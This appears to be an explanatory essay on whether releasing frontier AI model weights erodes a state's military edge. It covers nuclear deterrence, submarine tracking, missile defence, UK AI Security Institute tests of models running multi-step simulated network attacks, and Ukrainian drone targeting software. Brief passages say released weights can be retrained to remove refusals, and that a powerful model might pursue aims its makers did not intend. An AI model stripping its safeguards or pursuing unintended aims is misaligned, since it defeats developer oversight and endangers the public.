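# Does Releasing Frontier AI Model Weights Undermine a State's Military Advantage?

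## What is the argument, and who makes it?

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model does well at its tasks. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model and train it further for their own purposes. Some companies publish the file, while others keep it and sell access to the model. Since at least 2024, investors, developers and officials have argued over whether a company that publishes a highly capable model gives away its own country's military advantage.

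### What a release hands over

A closed model runs on the developer's servers, and customers send requests and receive answers without access to the weights. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or switch the model off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users run it on their own machines, offline if they like, so the developer can do none of these things. Users can also train the model further on their own data, to adapt it to a special task or to remove refusals that the developer trained into it.

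Publishers of weights often withhold the training data and training code, so purists reserve the term "open source" for fuller releases. A foreign army that downloads the weights can therefore run and alter the model, but it does not get the means to make the next one.

A developer cannot take back model weights after releasing them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest open-weight model in July 2026, with about 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, and every copy is as good as the original. A licence can forbid military use, but no court will enforce it against a foreign military. Both sides of the debate accept that release is permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories that supports publishing weights, concedes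 that released weights are out of the developer's hands and that altered versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, says released weights "cannot be withdrawn".

### Autonomous weapons and decisive advantage

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the American rules on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that meets this definition is still autonomous if a human supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

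So the test is who picks the target, which has little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives two examples of how odd the results can be. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, arguably qualifies as autonomous. The American firm Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which makes them semi-autonomous in use.

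The department allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it has never precisely defined. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, though much of what people fear from capable AI is hacking. The wording may change soon. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and officials were still working on it in September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report.

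A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to prevail over all its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. This is a high bar, because an army with far better drones might win every land battle and still not dare to press an enemy that can destroy its cities. The phrase comes from the literature on superintelligent machines. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses it without defining it. In that paper, an AI system or a coalition of AI systems might gain the advantage, whereas strategists now use the phrase for a state.

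### Five premises

No single author sets out the whole case step by step. Put together from what its supporters do write, it runs like this:

1. The state with the most capable AI, able to use it in autonomous weapons, gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The weights carry that advantage, so that whoever has the file has what counts.
3. Rival states can turn published weights into fighting power.
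4. Those rivals would not soon have had a comparable model anyway, whether by training one, stealing one, downloading someone else's, or distilling one (training their own model on the outputs of a better one).
5. What the publishing state gains from the release, in trade, in research or in its own armed forces, does not make up for the loss.

From these it follows that a company which publishes its best model gives its country's advantage away.

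The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who thought each was 80 per cent likely, and independent of the others, should put the chance that all five are true at only about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The premises aren't really independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly doubt adds up. A defender can fairly reply by replacing "decisive" with "considerable", which makes most of the premises easier to believe. The conclusion is then only that publishing the weights reduces the state's advantage to some degree, and the dispute is about how much and for how many months.

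The argument also applies most strongly to the country with the best models. A country whose companies publish the second-best models gives its rivals little that they lack. In 2026 the most capable models are American and closed, while the leading published ones are Chinese. The case is therefore mainly an argument against leading American developers publishing the weights of their best models, which they are not doing at present.

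### Bostrom's version

Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, was writing when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their AI research in public and the newly founded OpenAI had openness in its name. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas promptly, and he did not mention weights.

The main step in Bostrom's argument is that openness shrinks the leader's margin. Developers progress at different speeds because they differ in algorithms, code, data and compute (the chips and running time that a model needs). Openness removes the first two differences, so more developers come close to the state of the art. Bostrom cared about the margin chiefly because of safety. Suppose that making a finished system controllable takes six more months of work. A leader with a comfortable margin can do that work and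 stay ahead, but a leader in a tight race would lose first place to a less careful developer.

The paper discusses military power only briefly. Bostrom suggests that attack might turn out easier than defence in drone weaponry, and he mentions submarine-tracking robots that could upset nuclear deterrence. He writes that publishing the code of autonomous weapons "seems undesirable" and that he has heard nobody propose it. But he does not think an exception for weapons would settle much, because basic AI research serves every application.

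Bostrom also sees an advantage for rich states. If everyone has the same algorithms, the state with the most compute leads, and compute depends on wealth and governments can partly control it. Publishing weights removes part of this advantage, because it gives away the result of the training compute along with the ideas, and the recipient needs only enough chips to run the model. His reasoning about openness therefore applies more strongly to a released model's weights than to the code he had in mind, though the publisher's chips still matter for the next model.

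Bostrom did not recommend secrecy. He called his analysis tentative, judged the near-term effects of openness mostly good, and noted that information released long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could start open and close later, but one that keeps that option cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

### "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

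The nationalist version of the argument came from venture capitalists. At the end of February 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, partly for abandoning its early openness. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, defended the company on X. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, accused him of lobbying to ban open source. Khosla replied on 2 March, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" (Confino 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). He added that AI was more serious for national security than the Manhattan Project, and that the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China that it had to win.

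The comparison is inexact. Someone with a published bomb design would still have needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which was the hard part, while someone with published weights needs only computers, though perhaps a great many. But a bomb is already a weapon, and a language model has to be built into one. Khosla was also concerned with more than military advantage. In the posts Confino quotes, he talks about winning "economically and politically globally" and doesn't mention autonomous weapons.

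Andreessen replied by following Khosla's comparison through. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, and the danger was that the Chinese Communist Party would get hold of it, then the laboratories would need security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead, he wrote, they had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". A spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops, and he assumed that China was already getting nightly downloads of American research and code. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, quotes his conclusion that the government must nationalise OpenAI at once, and explains that Andreessen did not want this. He was showing where Khosla's premise led, and he wrote that "every part of this is absurd" and that "AI isn't nukes, it's math."

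Two objections to this argument are in tension with each other. One is that AI is nothing like a bomb, so there is no such advantage to protect. The other is that any advantage has already leaked, so a company protects nothing by keeping its weights private. Andreessen offered no evidence for the nightly downloads he alleged, though Musk agreed that a state could easily steal weights. Even if both men were right about weak security, it would not follow that companies should publish their weights. A thief may fail, and has to succeed again with each new model. Theft also gives the weights to one government, while publication gives them to all. Khosla's practical answer was roughly that the state should provide cyber protection for the most advanced AI and require companies to have it.

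Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead attacked the motives of those seeking restrictions. He wrote that some people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open-source AI, and that some of them invoked "military and economic security" to do it. Confino judged that neither camp wanted to ban either approach outright. Two years later, Khosla's position had not changed. Gordon (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*, quotes him saying again that "we are in a techno-economic war".

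### The exchange of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, Washington was as worried about Chinese weights coming in as about American weights going out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the dispute to the debut of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distilling American ones. On 24 July much of the American software industry replied with its open letter, whose signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen's firm and the defence contractor Palantir. Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety to protect its business, though the signatories also have commercial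 interests.

The signatories say little about the military question. They never use the word "China", and they mention the armed forces once, as users of systems that rely on open-source software. They argue that America's lead in AI will depend less on any single frontier model than on whether a strong open ecosystem spreads into every sector. In their view, publishing weights lets firms build on advanced models without training their own, preserves competition, and frees customers from dependence on one supplier. Their security argument is about cyberattacks. Attackers already use advanced AI, they say, so defenders need models of similar strength, and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that attackers could breach. They warn that early restrictions would drive innovation overseas. They regard distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal remedies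 when it is unlawful.

Amodei replied the following Monday. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build models more powerful than America's and use them for "permanent military superiority" or for deep repression at home. He wrote that whether anyone publishes the weights is "irrelevant" to this fear, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), for drones and to its security ministry for surveillance. His second fear is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that a powerful model will have aims its makers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may well pose more of this second kind of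 risk than closed ones, since developers can hardly police them.

To address the first fear, he wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, which he says cannot overtake the American frontier without them. He also wants it to stop industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models within a few months of that frontier. To address the second, he wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with China taking part if it is willing. He rejects the signatories' assumption that wide access favours the defender. In biology he expects it to favour the attacker, who might weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years.

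Set against the five premises, the positions look like this. Some entries are inferences from what a person wrote about something nearby.

| Premise | Khosla (2024) | Andreessen (2024) | Signatories (2026) | Amodei (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best AI gives a decisive advantage | Accepts, mostly in economic and political terms | Rejects | Do not discuss it; they see leadership in wide use | Accepts, as his chief fear |
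| The weights carry it | Assumes so | Grants it only for the sake of argument | Doubt that any one model decides leadership | Accepts in part; control of chips matters more to him |
| Rivals can turn weights into force | Assumes so | Does not discuss it | Discuss only cyberattack | Assumes so for a state's own models |
| Rivals have no substitute soon | Accepts, if the laboratories are secure | Rejects, because of theft | Lean against; restrictions push innovation abroad | Accepts while chip controls hold; distillation cuts the gap to months |
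| The gains do not make up the loss | Accepts | Rejects | Reject | Leaves it to testing, model by model |

Amodei's "irrelevant" refers to models that an authoritarian state's own developers build, and he is plainly right that the PLA needs no public download of those. Khosla was asking about an American company that publishes the best model in the world. Amodei does not discuss that case, but his reasoning bears on it. If chips hold China back, and if copying a model's outputs is enough to bring it within months of the frontier, then having the weights would bring it closer still, at least until the next American model. Someone who accepts his account of the race has reason to worry about an American frontier release on military grounds, as well as over cyberattacks and viruses.

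Khosla and Amodei share the first premise, and neither argues for it at length in these exchanges. Khosla asserts it through an analogy. Amodei cites Vice President Vance, who warned that authoritarian regimes have used stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces, and the American intelligence agencies, which in their 2026 threat assessment described foreign progress in AI as a challenge to the country's security advantages. Both claims are much weaker than a claim of permanent superiority.

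## Would the most capable AI give a state a decisive military advantage?

Khosla and Amodei left the first premise mostly undefended, but other writers have argued for it in detail, though they define "decisive" differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom meant an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt his definition in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) to argue against racing for such an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the advantage as an ability to get one's way across every lever of power, and to keep that ability indefinitely.

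### The case from faster science

The most forceful case for a decisive advantage is *The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024), part of the series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He argues that once AI systems outperform the best human scientists, a developer could run billions of copies of them, and he expects these to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years would equal twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress in weapons technology.

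He illustrates the effect of such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared positions, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be enough for a decisive advantage if AI systems speed up their own improvement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems take over most AI research, so the pace of progress depends on how good they are, and the state with the best systems pulls further ahead. It then uses them to design and mass-produce weapons that its rivals cannot counter, and with those weapons it can force the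 rivals to stop their own AI programmes. The argument assumes that the leader keeps control of its systems. Francis (2026), whose company sells AI to police forces, adds that atomic weapons and stealth gave only temporary advantages, whereas a lead in self-improving AI could grow with time.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, they compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish who conquered the Aztecs. The comparison supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because Cortés's victory also depended on smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies.

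In his fullest statement, the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, though he grants that continued exponential progress "is not certain". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that he means machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields, which work without supervision and could produce weapons systems, among other things. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he lists swarms of fully autonomous weapons and AI strategic advisers among the tools autocracies could use to oppress their citizens.

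His company, Anthropic, takes a more modest position. Its policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), argues that tighter chip controls and a stop to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028. It says the competition has no finish line at which one side wins for good, and it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster and more widely. Accepting that concession means rejecting the strict form of the first premise, that the best model is enough.

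The same paper claims that a state could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years", a forecast by a company with an interest in the policies it recommends. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of an "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs". That is unkind, but much of the argument depends on the claim about weeks, which needs evidence.

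### Nuclear weapons and the second strike

The Gulf War is a poor guide to a contest between nuclear powers because Iraq, unlike Russia and China, could not destroy Washington. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, based their 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs* on this point and explained it at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

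Their argument depends on the secure second strike, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force. While a state has it, rivals can press it on minor matters, but they risk nuclear war if they threaten its territory or its government's survival. Winter-Levy calls such disputes a "balance of nerves", in which the side willing to run more risk tends to win. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither gap has let Washington dictate to Moscow or Pyongyang on the issues those governments care about most.

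A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world". It also argues that if AI breaks deterrence, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

For a decisive advantage, then, a leader would have to take away its rivals' second strike. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the most detailed recent argument that AI could make this possible, perhaps by the mid-2030s. He lists six things that an attacker must do at once:

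- keep the enemy from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack;
- find and destroy its submarines;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its missile silos;
- shoot down whatever missiles survive;
- overcome the moral taboo on using nuclear weapons.

In his view these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them at scale cost too much, and AI could bring the cost down.

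An attack meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the rival has 100 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it is about 90 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker needs a 99.99 per cent chance against each target. Even one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Real failures would not be independent, however. If the rival hides every launcher with the same trick, the attacker either sees through it and destroys them all, or fails and dozens survive.

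Some strategists favour "damage limitation", as American policy long has. On this view, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so being able to destroy even part of an enemy's nuclear force makes American threats more believable. Most academic specialists disagree and think that any surviving force of even moderate size deters. Winter-Levy says that how much damage a state will accept is a political question that no technology settles. If the damage-limitation view is right, AI could bring a real strategic gain well before it could help destroy an enemy's entire force.

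### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that submarines sometimes collide underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar that can show a moving submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale also proposes satellites that measure depth with laser pulses. In clear weather, these could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface.

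He concedes that satellites would catch only glimpses of submarines, and that an attacker would need underwater drones to follow them continuously. Winter-Levy questions this step because most such drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number. The defender would also respond, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jamming signals, or keeping its submarines near home waters that it can guard, as Russia and China do. Tom Stefanick, whose analysis Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

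AI looks more useful for finding mobile launchers. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and it can train software on pictures of Chinese launchers from parades in Beijing. An attacker could bombard the whole area where a launcher must be, and AI would reduce the number of warheads needed by shrinking that area. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, hide launchers in tunnels or drive them faster. In a crisis it could also shoot down satellites.

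Most of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI, so a state can be far behind in AI and still protect its retaliatory force. They also reduce safety, since a missile truck that drives faster is more likely to crash. AI may even help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that the RAND scholar Edward Geist expects AI to make military deception more effective, creating what he calls a "fog of war machine". James Fearon wrote on the nuclear revolution for the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

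Some historical evidence supports the optimists about AI, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the U.S. Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. American tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, but states do go through periods of vulnerability.

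### Disabling an enemy's networks

Of the ways AI could give a state a decisive military advantage, hacking is the one where it has made the most visible progress. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to the U.S. Senate based on a paper Mitre wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, lists the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" as the first problem. His example is an AI so good at finding and using weaknesses in enemy systems that it delivers a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack that completely disables the enemy's ability to strike back by cyber means. This would be a formidable weapon, but it would leave the enemy's missiles in place.

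The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has the most useful measurements. Its researchers built a simulated corporate network in which an AI agent must complete 32 steps by itself to carry out a full attack, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. In a March 2026 study, they compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each with a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A budget ten times larger raised scores by up to 59 per cent.

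In April the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 on the larger budget.

This is fast progress, and later models will be able to do at least as much as the April results showed. But the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute said it could not tell from the test whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

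Defeating a state would be much harder than that. American nuclear command alone consists of more than 150 systems, including early-warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Nuclear powers use several networks with different software, and some parts may not be digital. An attacker would have to disable as much as possible at once. It could not rehearse on the real targets, because an intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Even total success might not stop retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters that can tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking is the most plausible way AI could affect nuclear command,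 but he expects it to give an attacker, at most, more time to find submarines and launchers.

The same skill also helps defenders. The most concrete figure in Anthropic's paper is that the developers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave a general reason to expect this in their 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, which is about what happens when both sides put more resources into a conflict. If attacker and defender each search a piece of software only a little, the attacker will probably find some flaw the defender missed. If both search nearly everything, the defender has already found and repaired the flaws the attacker turns up. More effort by both sides therefore favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive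 scaling.

Their model applies to published weights, though supporters of restriction seldom discuss this. A release lets both sides search harder for flaws, and whether that favours the attacker depends on how much each side has already searched and how quickly the defender installs repairs. But the model compares only equal increases in searching, so it should not reassure a state whose rival has a better AI model and does not release it.

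### Missile defence

If an attacker could shoot down the missiles that survived its first strike, it would not need to find them all before striking. It would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at twenty times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all within about 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentions plans for a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could possibly stop North Korea's arsenal, but certainly not Russia's.

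Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar of the other's spending. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, which gives the side building missiles a large cost advantage. If automated engineering cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage instead.

But that is a hundredfold fall in price, and he forecasts an "order of magnitude", or tenfold. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million. The two sides' costs would then be equal, not counting any decoys the attacker added.

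Even the tenfold cut is hard to get from his figures. He uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on the direct cost of what they sold. If AI made everything except the direct costs free, total spending would fall by between a half and two thirds. For the total to fall to a tenth, the direct costs would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths.

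Pimpale can answer that much of the price of components comes from engineering and testing. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. But a state that orders tens of thousands of interceptors already spreads its research costs over many units, so most of what it pays is for manufacturing. AI without robots helps least with manufacturing, and Pimpale says that his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics.

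Even a perfect missile shield might not give a state a decisive advantage, because its enemies could attack in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a desperate state might smuggle a bomb into an enemy port. Ukraine has already smuggled weapons deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

### Massed autonomous forces

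*Situational Awareness* also describes armies of robots, billions of drones, and mouse-sized machines that creep behind enemy lines to sabotage nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner expects these to come from industrial growth. Once AI can control robots well, he argues, factories can run without workers and build more factories, and the leading economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. The leader would then win by outproducing its rivals.

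Besides a capable model, the case requires engineers to solve robotics and the state to find energy and raw materials for the factories. The state must then carry the drones to the enemy, perhaps across an ocean. Such a force could overwhelm a state without nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear state, it would also have to reach submarines at sea before they fired, which drones on land could not do. The next section covers the software the weapons would run on board.

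Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning also applies to ground war. When armies are small, the attacker can concentrate where the border is unguarded, so growth on both sides helps the attacker at first. Once the defender has enough forces to hold the whole border, further growth helps the defender. Cheap drones could push two equally equipped armies towards the point where growth helps the defender. If only the leading state had them, they would instead make it easier for that state to attack, at least until its rival built its own.

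### Faster weapons research

The mechanisms discussed so far are forecasts about particular weapons, but a superintelligent laboratory might invent something nobody has listed. This possibility is the hardest part of Aschenbrenner's case to refute, because critics have no specific device whose physics they could check.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, gives some support to the general expectation of speed. More than half of the respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Few of them, however, know how armies buy weapons. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics, including Fearon, who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. RAND's Mitre likewise told the Senate that, in the history of military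 innovation, the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough.

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If AI went from below human level to far above it in a few months, rivals might not have time to put countermeasures in place, even though many are cheap. He and Lalwani say such a takeoff could change their conclusion.

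How the leader uses its AI also affects how much warning its rivals get. They would see hundreds of satellites and thousands of interceptors being deployed over years, but they would not see improvements in the software that analyzes intelligence the leader already collects. The most dangerous AI lead is therefore probably one that suddenly makes the leader much better at finding launchers in data it already has. Even then, a president would have to order a nuclear attack based on the output of a system that nobody had tested in war. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack, and they did not want another war.

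Pimpale thinks this reluctance might weaken. More accurate missiles allow smaller warheads with little fallout, and he cites estimates that a disarming strike could kill tens of thousands of people rather than the tens of millions that Cold War planners expected. The estimates may be right, but they hold only if the strike works.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that sole possession of superintelligence would give a state an overwhelming advantage, and they conclude that no great power will let another obtain it. They expect rivals to wreck any state's bid for dominance. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies or bomb data centres. They call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already holds between the AI powers because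 data centres are large and easy to damage.

If they are right, the first premise could be true and still have no practical effect, because sabotage would stop every leading state before it gained a decisive advantage.

Critics have good reasons to doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. A missile launch is a clear event, but there is no agreed point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that current measurements are imprecise. Two governments could disagree about whether the same project threatened them. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only early, because once the leader has trained sufficiently capable systems, an attack on its next training run no longer closes the gap. A rival must therefore act before it can be sure of the danger, and an attack on a data centre or its staff would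 probably start a war.

Whether a government would risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI lead depends on how it sees the alternative. *Demonstrating Restraint* takes seriously the possibility that adversaries would do so to avoid a threat to their sovereignty. Winter-Levy suspects they would not, because leaders know what nuclear war looks like but do not know whether life under another state's AI supremacy would be so bad. Aschenbrenner fears "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the West, and he would try to prevent them by offering China a share of AI's peaceful benefits in return for a non-proliferation deal.

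Sabotage could be a danger even if the theory fails as a guarantee. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, and a state would have a motive for it if it merely believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and his colleagues similarly argue that unjustified fears could still make governments quick to strike first in a crisis. They also note that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

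Under the logic of mutual sabotage, publishing a leading state's model weights would give rivals less reason to attack the data centre that trained the model. They could download the model themselves, and an attack could not destroy the copies already in circulation. This would hold only while the published model was the leader's best, because rivals would still have reason to attack if the leader kept back a stronger one.

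### Useful, large and decisive leads

"Advantage" covers three different things in this debate, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

A useful lead helps a state do better what it already does, such as finding flaws in software, reading intelligence quickly and not wasting shells. The British institute's measurements and the repairs to Firefox are good evidence that the best models give this kind of lead in cyber work. Such leads can be brief, and the enemy can often buy something that works nearly as well.

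A large lead in military technology would let a state defeat a strong conventional army quickly, as the coalition did in 1991. No state has yet shown that AI can provide such a lead, and Aschenbrenner's comparison to that war holds only if AI brings twenty years or more of technical progress and troops can use it. It is still reasonable to worry that this could happen over several years. The lead could matter a great deal even if it didn't affect nuclear forces, because two nuclear powers might fight a limited war over a third country, and the better conventional force could win. Even a large technological lead doesn't guarantee victory, since the United States had one in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

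To gain a decisive lead, in the sense of the first premise, the leading state would have to eliminate every nuclear rival's ability to retaliate after a first strike, or find a way around it that nobody has yet described. On present evidence, that looks unlikely in the next several years. The case that it could happen depends on a very fast AI takeoff, or on several enormous building programmes that rivals fail to answer. Nobody can rule out a very fast takeoff, so it would be wrong to put the chance at zero.

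Releasing weights could undermine the weaker kinds of lead more easily than a decisive one. A useful lead in hacking or intelligence work comes mostly from the model itself, so a rival that downloads the weights could share in it almost at once. A decisive lead would also require satellites, interceptors and drone factories, which the rival would have to build itself. Self-improving AI is the exception. Aschenbrenner warns that if China stole the weights of a model able to do AI research by itself, it could start its own intelligence explosion. The same would be true if a company published the weights.

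## Do autonomous weapons depend on frontier models?

The second premise is that the military advantage comes from the weights. For autonomous weapons, this would be true only if the software that makes them autonomous were a frontier model or depended on one. The drones now flying over Ukraine run compact image-recognition programs on cheap computers, some of which cost $50 to $100 with the camera included. Large models like those behind ChatGPT are also used in war, but mostly on the ground, before the drone takes off.

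### The jobs inside a weapon system

"Autonomy" covers several tasks, and engineers use different software for each. The fullest public account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by CSIS, a Washington think tank that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Some of it is already dated, given how quickly this war changes.

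To recognise a target, software must find an object in the camera picture, identify it, and follow it from frame to frame. Ukrainian systems do this largely with convolutional neural networks, which look for small patterns, such as edges, and combine them into larger ones, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. Like frontier models, these networks learn from examples, but each does a narrow job. ZIR, one of the Ukrainian systems in the report, is a module about the size of a bar of soap. It can pick out infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks, lock on from a kilometre away, and hit a vehicle moving at 64 km/h. Its makers trained it on openly available data.

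During the war's first three years, a defence ministry team that analyses drone footage found that several small models, each specialised in one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive one. Large models have since become better at reading images, but the team's hardest cases were small, blurred objects, and general knowledge of the world probably helps little with those.

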